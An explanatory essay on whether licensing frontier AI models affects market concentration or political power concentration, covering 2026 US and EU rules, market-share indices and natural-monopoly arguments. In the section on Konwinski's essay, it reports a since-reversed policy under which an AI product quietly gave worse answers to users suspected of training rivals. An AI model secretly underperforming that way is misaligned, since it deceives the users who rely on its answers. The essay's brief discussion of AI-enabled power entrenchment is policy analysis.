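# Market concentration and concentration of political power in frontier AI: which one does licensing affect?

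## What market concentration, political power and licensing mean here

"Licensing will concentrate power" is a common objection to requiring companies to get a government's permission before they train or release the most capable AI models. Some people who raise it mean that only a few firms will sell AI, and will charge too much for it or let its quality slip. Others mean that whoever controls the most capable AI could rule or coerce everyone else without answering to anyone.

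In 2026, critics in the United States raised concerns about both market concentration and political power over the same scheme, the Trump administration's voluntary framework for officials to review new models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies that attended a White House meeting agreed to the framework, while the administration kept its text from the public. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that this favors incumbents, because the firms that had read the rules were the big ones and open-source developers had mostly not seen them. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that officials could, hypothetically, secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to the newest models before an election and refuse it to the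 Democrats. Inviting small labs to the next preview would address Stan's complaint but not the Center's, because officials could still choose which party saw a model first.

### Market concentration and market power

Market concentration is the degree to which a few sellers account for the sales in a defined market. The AI chip market is extremely concentrated. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, put Nvidia's share at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026. Market power is a seller's ability to keep prices above, or quality below, what competition would allow. The two often go together, but market power also depends on how easily customers can switch and how quickly rivals can expand. A firm with most of the sales may have little room to raise prices if its customers can leave within a week, and even a small firm may have a lot of room if its customers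 are unable to switch.

Antitrust law (competition law, in Europe) protects the process of competition, and through it the people who buy from firms or sell to them. It restricts cartels, mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and certain ways of gaining or keeping a monopoly, but it does not forbid firms from being large. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court held that illegal monopolisation requires both monopoly power and the wilful acquisition or maintenance of that power, as distinct from growth through a better product, business skill or historical accident. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), it added that charging a monopoly price is not in itself unlawful. European law similarly allows a firm to be dominant but forbids it to abuse that position.

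A company that leads in AI because it built the best model breaks no antitrust rule, even if it ends up with nearly all the customers. Antitrust enforcers also have little basis for acting on the worry that someone will use a model to watch dissidents or rig an election, because those acts may break other laws but need not raise prices.

### Political power, and what makes it dangerous

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Stead and Hobbs start from that definition in their work on AI. It is deliberately wide, and covers both a monopolist who gets his price from reluctant customers and a union that wins a strike. The political concern is narrower, and defining it takes two further ideas.

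One is coercion, which means getting your way by threatening to make others worse off than they would otherwise be, with prison, violence or the loss of their property. Selling an overpriced product isn't coercion if the buyer can turn it down, but the distinction is less clear when the buyer can't realistically refuse. Stead and Hobbs describe an actor who controls AI services that governments, industries and critical systems depend on, and who uses that control to dictate terms and resist regulation. A seller's threat to cut off a hospital system or a tax authority is much closer to coercion than a high subscription fee is.

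Concentration of political power here means that a few people can impose outcomes on the rest of society, and courts, legislatures, voters or rivals cannot effectively stop them. The definition includes this lack of accountability because every government coerces people, so coercion alone doesn't show that power is concentrated. Power is accountable when somebody else can demand reasons for a decision, block it, reverse it, or remove the person who made it. For example, a prime minister with a large majority has a great deal of power but still faces courts and the next election.

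Stead and Hobbs use a stricter definition of an extreme case. AI must help a small group gain power, the group must severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must entrench itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Their definition is also broader, because it counts economic power as well as political, military and ideological power. A developer that sold its AI to everyone and kept almost all of the economic gain could qualify. Since "power concentration" in this literature can refer to government, wealth or both, it helps to check which one a writer means.

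### Frontier models and who trains them

Training is the computation that produces a model from data. Release means letting outsiders use the model, either through the developer's servers or by publishing its weights, the numbers that anyone with enough hardware can use to run it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones of its day, so the models that qualify change every few months.

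The Center for American Progress says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead. It lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, as other developers of frontier models. A current list should also include SpaceX, whose AI arm makes the Grok models.

A law is hard to apply if its definitions keep changing, so legislators look for a fixed test, usually the amount of computation used in training. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill before Congress, would cover systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Developers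 can check for themselves whether they meet such a threshold. But computation gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold will eventually cover developers who are well behind the leaders unless someone keeps updating it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have a cabinet secretary do so every year.

President Trump's executive order behind the review framework, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, uses a different test, based on how good a model is at cyber operations. The agencies measure this with a classified benchmarking process, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered". This test tracks the danger more closely than a count of computing operations does, but a developer may have to ask the government whether the rules apply to its model.

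### Licences, approvals, registration and audits

A licence is permission that must be obtained from an authority before training, using or releasing an AI model. The authority can refuse the licence, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. In public debate, people use the word for several arrangements that give officials very different amounts of control.

| Instrument | What it covers | What the authority can do in advance | Example |
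|---|---|---|---|
| Developer licence | The organisation | Refuse it the right to do the work at all | Permits under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
| Model approval | One model or one release | Hold back that model while the developer works on others | Sign-off on high-risk systems in the National AI Charter Act |
| Registration | The organisation or the model | Take note, and ask questions | The EU's duty to notify very large models |
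| Outside audit | The developer's practices | Nothing, unless a law makes passing a condition of release | Illinois's yearly audits from 2028 |

Under the superintelligence bill, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue the permits. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, notes that laboratories would also have to give its secretary complete access to their systems and data centres. The National AI Charter Act combines a charter for the company with federal approval for each high-risk system, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal has published the Act as a framework but has not introduced it as a bill.

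The word "license" in a bill's text can also mislead. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license the outside organisations that assess AI companies, not the companies themselves, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

A power to block models is similar to model approval. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft in which Senate negotiators wanted such a power. If officials do nothing, a developer that needs a licence has to wait, but one subject only to a blocking power can go ahead. An understaffed or hostile office therefore can't use a blocking power to stop a model just by leaving a form unanswered.

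Licensing can also be de facto, meaning that an arrangement is voluntary in law but developers need official consent in practice. Identifying a scheme of this kind requires looking at what happens to a developer that refuses, because the text of the rules won't settle the question.

### Where the licensing proposal came from

The licensing proposal became widely known on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He suggested a new agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke safety standards. That July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, set out a fuller case in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to show regulators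 what developers were doing, and a way to enforce compliance, for which licensing was one option. They thought licensing was warranted only for the riskiest activities, and warned that applying it to the systems of 2023 could burden developers more than the danger justified. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing by an independent body in a bipartisan outline for legislation. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required only reporting, for the largest training runs, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025.

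### The law in December 2026

No US federal law requires a developer to obtain a licence before training or releasing a model. In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, Trump expressly declined to authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A commentary in Just Security argued that he could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and that the courts would have stopped any attempt.

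The order set up a voluntary review. A developer may ask whether its model counts as covered, give federal agencies access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described this as stopping short of formal licensing and worried that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

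Critics on both left and right call it licensing anyway. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, argues that the order created a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" whose requirements nobody knows, including the administration. The Center for American Progress largely agrees. Both base their argument on what officials did after the order, especially the Commerce Department's use of export controls in June to take Anthropic models out of public use. The administration had lifted those controls by early July (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two sources are not independent.

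A second voluntary instrument followed on 29 September, when six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments on model controls and audits. Arnold & Porter point out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that such commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct even for companies that never signed. CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) that the signatories agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

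Binding American rules come from the states, and the main ones require disclosure or checks rather than permission. *United States*, a survey of these rules by the lawyer Tam, lists four. Since January 2026, large developers in California have had to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut has narrower rules on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. This pattern fits the finding in *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, that in the period to June 2026 modest bills that mirrored industry practice passed and the most demanding ones failed.

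The European Union does not license general-purpose models either, so a developer needs no approval before release, but the EU has stronger powers over these models. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, above which the law presumes a systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict a model in the European market, withdraw it or recall it.

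The position in the United States could change after January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in their *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trump keeps his veto, and overriding it takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. To impose a licence that he opposed, the Democrats would need up to 31 more votes in the House and at least 11 Republican senators. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), see openings for bipartisan bills but call the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Bills that have not passed when the old Congress ends, including the superintelligence ban, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

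## How to tell which kind of concentration a claim is about

Four questions usually show which of the two concerns someone has in mind when they say that a rule will "concentrate power".

| Question | If the worry is market concentration | If the worry is political power |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the concentrated thing? | Sellers | People who can give orders |
| What does it let them do? | Set prices, or let quality slip | Remove other people's choices |
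| Who suffers? | Customers | Also people who buy nothing |
| What would end the harm? | A rival seller | A court, a legislature or a veto |

The two kinds of concentration can be hard to tell apart because the same company may have both market share and political power. An AI developer sells access to its models, and its executives decide what those models will and won't do. When a claim names a company, it helps to ask whether the complaint is about the company's share of sales or the power held by the few people who run it.

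One way to tell the two kinds of concentration apart is by whether people can refuse those who hold the power. A customer can go without an overpriced subscription, but a protester can't opt out of a police force's face-recognition system.

"Customers" is shorthand for people who deal with the seller or would like to. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, point out that firms with market power can also harm workers and suppliers. A high price also hurts people who would have bought at a lower one. But political power can reach people who have never had anything to do with the company whose AI is used against them.

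The quickest test is often to ask what would end the harm. If a second company began selling an equally good model at half the price, that should ease worries about market concentration. It shouldn't ease the worry that officials will use AI to pick out dissidents, because the officials could buy the cheaper model too.

The answers sometimes fall in both columns. In that case the person is usually making two claims, and each needs its own evidence.

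### Four combinations

These questions are useful because either kind of concentration can be high while the other is low.

| | Little concentration of political power | Great concentration of political power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low market concentration** | Supermarkets in a large city | Facial recognition for the Chinese police |
| **High market concentration** | An English water company | The East India Company |

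Supermarkets are the easy case. Goldstein and Salib put the profit margins of American grocery stores at around 1%. A shopper in a large city who dislikes one store's prices can walk to another, and no store can do much to a person who stays away. (Some small towns have only one shop, so the example wouldn't hold everywhere.)

Thames Water is a monopoly without political power. Households in London and the Thames Valley can't choose another water supplier or realistically refuse to buy water. Yet when the company wanted to raise bills by 53% over five years, before inflation, the regulator Ofwat allowed only 35% in December 2024. Since 1999, the law has also barred water companies in England and Wales from cutting off households that don't pay, which removed the threat that would have given them the most power over people. Customers may still pay too much for poor service, which is the ordinary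 harm of a monopoly, but the company answers to a regulator, the courts and Parliament.

The East India Company had both market power and political power. From 1600 it held a monopoly of England's trade with Asia, and from 1765 it also collected the taxes of Bengal, backed by its own army. Parliament opened the India trade to other British merchants in 1813 and ended the company's last monopoly, over trade with China, in 1833. The company went on governing much of India until 1858, when Parliament transferred its rule to the Crown. Rivals could trade with India for 45 years before the company stopped ruling it, and even then the people of India couldn't vote their new rulers out. The nearest equivalent in AI would be the supplier that Stead and Hobbs imagine, whose services governments can't do without.

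### Great power in a competitive market

The remaining combination is the least intuitive. It matters most for licensing because it shows whether keeping the AI market competitive would be enough to prevent political power from becoming concentrated.

Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, imagine the AI industry in 2045 if it doesn't become a monopoly. They suppose that the world economy grows by 10% a year, from about $110 trillion to $672 trillion, and that four leading AI companies have automated roughly 6% of it. Each company takes in $10 trillion a year. But competition among them, and from fast followers selling slightly older capabilities cheaply, keeps prices close to the cost of energy and computing. Profit margins fall to about 1%, leaving each company with $100 billion in annual profit. Apple and Google each earn about that much now, in an economy a sixth of the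 size.

In their introduction, Goldstein and Salib add that these companies would be "immensely powerful", but they never argue for it. When they work through the scenario, they list six features, including huge revenues and a fall in wealth inequality, but not power. They also say that we can learn little from their case against monopoly about where other kinds of power will lie.

Control over automated work is a better argument than revenue for thinking that these companies could have great power, because they spend nearly all of the $10 trillion on energy and computing. If four companies' models did 6% of all the work in the world economy, that could include work in hospitals, banks and police forces. A few people inside one company might then be able to change how all of those institutions operate. Customers could switch to a rival, but only after they noticed that something was wrong.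 It is therefore plausible that a company with very low profit margins could be very powerful, provided that nobody outside it can check or overrule the people who direct its models.

The scenario also doesn't fit the low-concentration row perfectly, because four companies with $10 trillion in sales each might well account for most of the market, even if none of them could raise prices.

China provides a real case. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether local police bought facial-recognition systems in response to unrest, and whether the systems then helped to suppress it. They gathered news reports of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They combined these with nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, of which 28,023 were between public security agencies and facial-recognition firms. They then compared prefectures,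 the level of local government below the province, from one quarter to the next.

When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), public security agencies' purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. A third factor, such as a local boom, could have caused both increases. To address this, the researchers isolated the part of unrest that they could predict from local weather combined with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day. A thunderstorm can keep people off the streets but has no obvious bearing on police purchasing plans. This method gave a larger effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

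Testing whether the systems worked was harder, because police bought more of them in the places most prone to unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at what happened when the weather favoured unrest. Where public security agencies had already bought one standard deviation more facial recognition, the effect of such weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller. Where they had also bought surveillance cameras, it was about half as large. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no detectable difference. This counts against the idea that well-run local governments both buy more technology and have less unrest.

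The result on suppression is less secure than the one on purchasing. It is statistically significant at the 5% level in two of the four versions that the researchers ran, and only at the 10% level in the other two. Also, no one assigned the technology at random. The evidence supports the modest claim that facial recognition added to the control that local authorities already had. Beraja and colleagues caution that they are not claiming China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

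The police had many suppliers to choose from, and none of the markets described here looks like a monopoly. Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms, and 1,095 of them won at least one public security contract. A few firms could still dominate, so market shares matter too. The largest seller of computer-vision software, the wider category that includes facial recognition, had about 11% of the Chinese market in 2020. SenseTime, citing the research firm IDC, says it had 22.8% in 2024. The two figures use different measures, and both are from after the contracts in the study. Cameras were more concentrated. Biometric Update's *Surveillance cameras to reach 1 billion by 2021* put the combined market share of two Chinese companies, Hikvision and Dahua, at 38%, but ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software*, which draws on government procurement notices, names seven other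 Chinese manufacturers of this kind of equipment.

The political power in this case belonged to the buyer. Local police and the party officials above them decided whom to watch, and the people they watched were not the customers. Another supplier would have given the police a cheaper or better system. A lively industry may even have helped the police. Firms that won a contract from a prefecture with recent unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6%, and Beraja and colleagues found no sign that firms without contracts were worse off as a result. Only a court or legislature with the power to restrain the police could have protected the protesters.

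### A claim that contains both concerns

*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, a July 2026 essay by Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, shows how easily concerns about market concentration and concentration of political power get mixed together. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, but he objects that a few private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who may work at the frontier and what research they may pursue. He also writes that training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars and that universities can barely get access to systems that grew out of their own research.

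Konwinski's main example is an Anthropic policy that allowed the company's product to give worse answers, without telling the user, when someone appeared to be using it to train a competing AI system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski thought the real problem was that the company had assumed the decision was its own to make.

Claims about concentration differ in whether companies or individuals hold what is concentrated, and Konwinski makes both kinds. He writes that companies own the largest computing clusters and employ much of the talent, so the market is not "a truly competitive market". He also complains about the people in charge, "a few individuals" whose permission researchers increasingly need.

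These people mostly have the power to shut others out. Konwinski says almost nothing about prices. Secretly giving worse answers to a customer who is building a rival product is a familiar ground for a competition complaint, since it lowers quality for that customer and may keep a competitor weak. Deciding which research may go ahead is closer to governing, but it falls well short of concentrated political power as defined earlier, because a researcher whom one developer turns away can try another or use an openly published model, and no one can punish the researcher for doing so.

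The harm falls first on researchers and founders of new companies, who are current or would-be customers. Konwinski thinks it spreads to everyone else because fewer independent scientists will be looking for dangerous mistakes. That gives the general public a reason to care, but it isn't yet an argument that anyone holds political power over them.

Konwinski's remedy is the clearest evidence that he is addressing market concentration rather than concentration of political power. He proposes a research commons, funded by governments and philanthropists, with enough computing power for independent scientists to work at the frontier. This rival source of supply could help researchers a good deal, and it would weaken a developer's ability to exclude them. It would not let anyone overrule a developer's decisions or stop an official from misusing a model. Konwinski remarks that good intentions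 "are not a governance system", but adding another laboratory would not create one either. He also concedes that the commons would never match the budgets of the largest companies, so those companies would probably keep some lead.

The essay therefore makes a reasonable case about competition and access to research, but a much weaker one about political power. Anyone who cites it against a licensing proposal should say which argument they are relying on.

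### Is the line artificial?

Some readers will object that economic domination is itself power over people, so sorting claims into market and political concentration hides what matters. The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale made a similar argument in 1923. He argued that an owner can withhold what other people need because the law will punish anyone who takes it, so even an ordinary market bargain is backed by state coercion.

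Stead and Hobbs apply the objection to AI, treating economic disempowerment as one route to extreme concentration of power. They point to AI replacing people's paid work, and to one country's economy far outgrowing the rest. They also observe that ordinary people have kept a stake in how society runs partly because others needed them to work, buy things, serve in the army and cooperate with government. If AI takes over those roles, people lose bargaining power as well as income, and a government that doesn't need them to work or fight has less reason to listen to them.

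Economic power can be dangerous, as political power can, and a single company can hold both at once, as the East India Company did.

The two kinds of power can be distinguished more narrowly by what would correct the problem, because a remedy for one can leave the other unchanged. Parliament took away the water companies' power to disconnect households without adding a competitor. In China, competition among more than a thousand suppliers did nothing to protect protesters.

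Stead and Hobbs's definition of an extreme case also leaves room for the distinction, because it requires entrenchment. A monopolist that a court can break up or a legislature can tax isn't entrenched, however rich it is. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) draw a similar line. They note that delegation to AI alone isn't permanent disempowerment, since people may still have the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Competition can help people replace the system, but the right to decide and the power to revise the arrangement depend on law and politics.

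Another problem with the objection is that market concentration and economic power are different things. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario, no AI company can overcharge, and customers get most of the benefit. Yet workers replaced by the models would lose the bargaining power that Stead and Hobbs describe, however many companies sold the models. Splitting up the largest developer wouldn't restore that power, and stronger competition might speed up the automation. Even if economic and political power can't be separated, there is still the question of whether a licence that changes the number of sellers affects either.

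## Measuring concentration in the market for AI models

To check whether a few firms dominate a market, competition authorities normally decide which products belong in it, find each seller's share of sales, combine the shares into a single number and compare that number with a threshold. A high number doesn't prove market power, so they then look at prices, how easily customers can switch and whether new firms can enter.

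### The index and its thresholds

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. One firm with the whole market gives 100², or 10,000. Squaring makes large firms count for more than their share of sales. Four firms with 25% each give an index of 2,500, but if one has 70% and the others 10% each, the index is 5,200. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index, which is easier to picture.

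Under the 2023 merger guidelines from the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a market is highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, roughly what five or six equal firms would give. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it would leave the index above 1,800 and raise it by more than 100 points, and the companies then have to argue otherwise. The same presumption applies if the merged firm would have over 30% of the market and the index would rise by more than 100 points, according to the National Law Review. The 2010 guidelines were more lenient, with thresholds of 2,500 and 200, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The 2023 version still appears to be in force, since Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights*, a digest of enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, relies on it.

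These thresholds govern only how the agencies treat mergers and don't bind courts. The Congressional Research Service was unsure whether courts would give market structure as much weight as the agencies do.

The hardest step is usually defining the market. The standard test is to imagine that one company controlled every product in the proposed market and raised prices by about 5%. If so many customers would leave that the increase would be unprofitable, the market is too narrow and should include whatever they would switch to. A company that pays for access to a developer's model might switch to running an openly published model on its own hardware, in which case open models belong in the market too. A software firm that depends on the best coding model might not accept a weaker one at any price.

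### Business customers

The best-known market shares are for business use of models through an API, a connection that lets a company's software send requests to a model and pay for each one. In *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, published in December 2025, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had 40% of this spending, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those three shares alone give:

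40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770

Meta, Cohere, Mistral and many smaller providers had the other 12%. One company holding all of it would have added only 144 points, so the index was between 2,770 and 2,914. That is well above 1,800 and about the level of a market split equally among three and a half firms.

Menlo, which discloses in its report that it invests in Anthropic, surveyed 495 decision-makers at US companies in November 2025. It asked how much of their AI work ran on each model, weighted the answers by the size of each application, and checked the results against public financial information where it could. The method is reasonable, but it measures spending indirectly.

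Menlo estimated that spending on model APIs totaled $12.5 billion in 2025, and Anthropic's estimated 40% share of that would be $5 billion. But Anthropic reported only $4.59 billion in revenue for the year, including chatbot subscriptions, in its October 2026 IPO prospectus, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. The figures may be compatible, because Anthropic's share was rising and the 40% describes the end of the year. Even so, Menlo's estimate of either the share or the market seems somewhat high.

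A survey of 100 executives at large companies for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, produced a very different ranking. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reported that OpenAI had about 56% of those companies' spending on models. That share alone gives an index of at least 3,136.

Each investor's survey put a company it had invested in first, but some of the gap between the surveys probably reflects differences in what they covered. Wang and colleagues left out AI coding start-ups and surveyed only companies with at least $500 million in revenue, while Menlo's weighting included applications built by start-ups, and Anthropic is strongest in coding. A third source, Langfuse (2025), which sells software for monitoring AI applications, put OpenAI at 55.3%, Google at 13.1% and Anthropic at 7.3%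 in September 2025.

| What the shares cover | Shares counted (%) | Index, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Business API use, mid-2025 (Menlo Ventures) | 32, 25, 20, 9, 1 | 2,131 |
| Business API use, late 2025 (Menlo Ventures) | 40, 27, 21 | 2,770 |
| Coding only, late 2025 (Menlo Ventures) | 54, 21 | 3,357 |
| Model spending by large companies, January 2026 (Wang and colleagues) | 56 | 3,136 |
| Model use, September 2025 (Langfuse) | 55.3, 13.1, 7.3 | 3,283 |

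Every row is above 1,800, so business use counts as highly concentrated whichever investor's figures one uses, though which company leads the market depends on the figures chosen.

The shares also go out of date quickly. Menlo's index rose by several hundred points in about half a year. Anthropic then took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), about three and a half times its revenue for all of 2025. Comparable sales figures from every developer, with business and consumer sales separated, would be better than any of these surveys, but Anthropic's prospectus covers only its own sales.

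### Consumer chatbots

Measuring concentration among consumer chatbots first requires deciding what to count. Revenue misses most of the use because many people pay nothing. If we count users, someone who uses two chatbots is counted twice. Website visits leave out phone apps. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, used estimated visits in July 2023, when OpenAI was the clear leader. They used the growth in traffic to Microsoft's Bing search engine after January of that year to guess how many Bing visits were for its chatbot.

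A precise set of shares isn't always necessary. Any firm with more than about 42.4% of a market takes the index past 1,800 on its own. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ChatGPT has 60% of chatbot use, Google's Gemini has 20%, and four others have 5% each:

60² + 20² + (4 × 5²) = 3,600 + 400 + 100 = 4,100

This market would be far more concentrated than Menlo's business market, and a different company would lead it. Suppose the market also includes the AI answers that Google shows in its search results, and that the shares become 45% for Google, 40% for OpenAI and 5% for each of three others. The index falls to 3,700 and Google takes the lead, although nobody has changed what they use.

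Revenue suggests that the consumer market is quite different from the business API market. Goldstein and Salib report that OpenAI was expected to take in more than $13 billion in 2025, nearly three times Anthropic's revenue that year. Yet Menlo put OpenAI well behind Anthropic in business API use at the end of 2025. OpenAI's much larger consumer business probably explains the difference. A merger between two chatbot companies would therefore need a separate calculation from a merger between two API suppliers, even if the same companies were involved.

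### Prices, switching and entry

If AI developers had a lot of market power, one would expect high or rising prices, customers with no realistic alternative, and few successful new firms.

Prices fell sharply in 2025. Goldstein and Salib compare two OpenAI models, o3 at $10 per million input tokens (roughly 750,000 English words) and the more capable GPT-5, launched that August at $1.25, an eighth of o3's list price. The cost of completing a task may have fallen by less, because models that reason at length use many more tokens per answer. Evidence from 2026 is less direct. Executives told Wang and colleagues that the total cost of using closed models was converging with that of open ones because developers and cloud companies had cut prices. The executives' companies still increased their average annual spending on models from about $4.5 million to $7 million in two years, but they may simply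 have used AI more.

Customers have been able to switch. By Menlo's estimates, OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, which would be very unusual if its customers were locked in. Wang and colleagues also found OpenAI losing ground, and 81% of the companies they surveyed were using or testing at least three model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. But Wang and colleagues reported that switching costs were rising. Many of OpenAI's customers kept using its older models because they had adopted those models early and the models worked well enough.

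Goldstein and Salib cite Google as evidence that new firms can enter the market. In 2017 Google looked like the obvious future monopolist, since it had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had plenty of money and computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it. This shows that entry was possible when a leading model cost much less to train. A firm starting now would need far more money, in addition to any costs of complying with regulation.

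### Could AI be a natural monopoly?

Even if developers compete hard today, the industry's costs could eventually leave only one of them standing. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two could. Economists express this as a condition called subadditivity:

C(Q<sub>1</sub> + Q<sub>2</sub>) < C(Q<sub>1</sub>) + C(Q<sub>2</sub>)

Here C(Q) is a firm's cost of producing an amount Q. The left side is the cost when one firm produces everything, and the right side is the cost when two firms split the output.

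Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and answering every customer's requests costs another $5 billion. One firm can serve the whole market for $6 billion. Two firms that split the customers equally spend $3.5 billion each, or $7 billion in total, because both have to train a model. Because one firm can serve the market at a lower total cost than two, the market is a natural monopoly.

The result can change if a firm's costs rise as it grows. Suppose one firm's data centres can handle only 60% of the requests, and serving the rest costs twice as much per request. It would pay $1 billion for training, $3 billion for the first 60% and $4 billion for the rest, a total of $8 billion. Two firms could still do the work for $7 billion.

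Vipra and Korinek argued early on that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly. Training a model is very expensive but running it is cheap, so the average cost falls as a developer gains customers. One company can also make several related models more cheaply than several companies can, and first movers have an advantage in obtaining staff, data and computing power. Their updated study reached a similar conclusion. *AI monopolies*, Economic Policy's summary of that study, cites the research group Epoch's estimate that Google spent $650 million training a Gemini model and that the cost of training the most advanced models was doubling every six months. New firms also face a shortage of free data because many websites have blocked AI companies from collecting their text. An estimated 79% of major US news sites had blocked OpenAI.

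According to Goldstein and Salib, the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman also argue that a popular model attracts users whose conversations provide training data. That data improves the model, which attracts still more users. A small early lead could then grow until no rival could catch up.

Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small compared with the market. Their figures are similar to those in the example above: about $1 billion for training, $5 billion for serving users and more than $10 billion in revenue. These figures technically meet the condition for a natural monopoly, since a single firm would save the cost of a second training run. But the $5 billion or so left after serving users could pay for several training runs, so several firms could survive if competition didn't push prices down too far.

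Anthropic's accounts show that its costs were much higher than this. Daily Sabah reports an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025, so the company spent about $12.7 billion to earn $4.59 billion. In the first half of 2026, its operating loss fell to $693 million on revenue of $16.29 billion. That fits Goldstein and Salib's view that developers lose money because they are investing ahead of growth. But a rival trying to match Anthropic would have had to find billions of dollars before it had many customers.

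### Fast followers

Goldstein and Salib argue mainly that a developer can match the best model for much less money if it is willing to wait. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a clearly better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure left out the cost of the research behind V3. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure also leaves out research costs, and that others can now reuse DeepSeek's research.

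They give two reasons to expect this to continue. Better techniques halve the cost of reaching a given level of capability about every eight months. Each further improvement also takes a disproportionate increase in computing power, so a developer can get close to the best model for much less than it cost.

The first reason is weaker when the wait is short. At that rate, a developer six months behind would still pay about 59% of what the leader paid. DeepSeek's model came out 21 months after GPT-4, when the cost based on the trend would have been about $16 million. The claim that a model becomes cheap to match within six months therefore depends mostly on the follower accepting a slightly worse model or learning from the leader's work.

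The two sides partly agree. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among models behind the frontier, and Goldstein and Salib accept that reaching the frontier takes enormous sums. Both cost trends can hold at once, which would make the best models harder to compete with while other models became cheaper. If the cost of training a frontier model doubles every six months, it grows from $650 million to $10.4 billion in two years. Over the same period, the cost of matching the original $650 million model falls to about $81 million.

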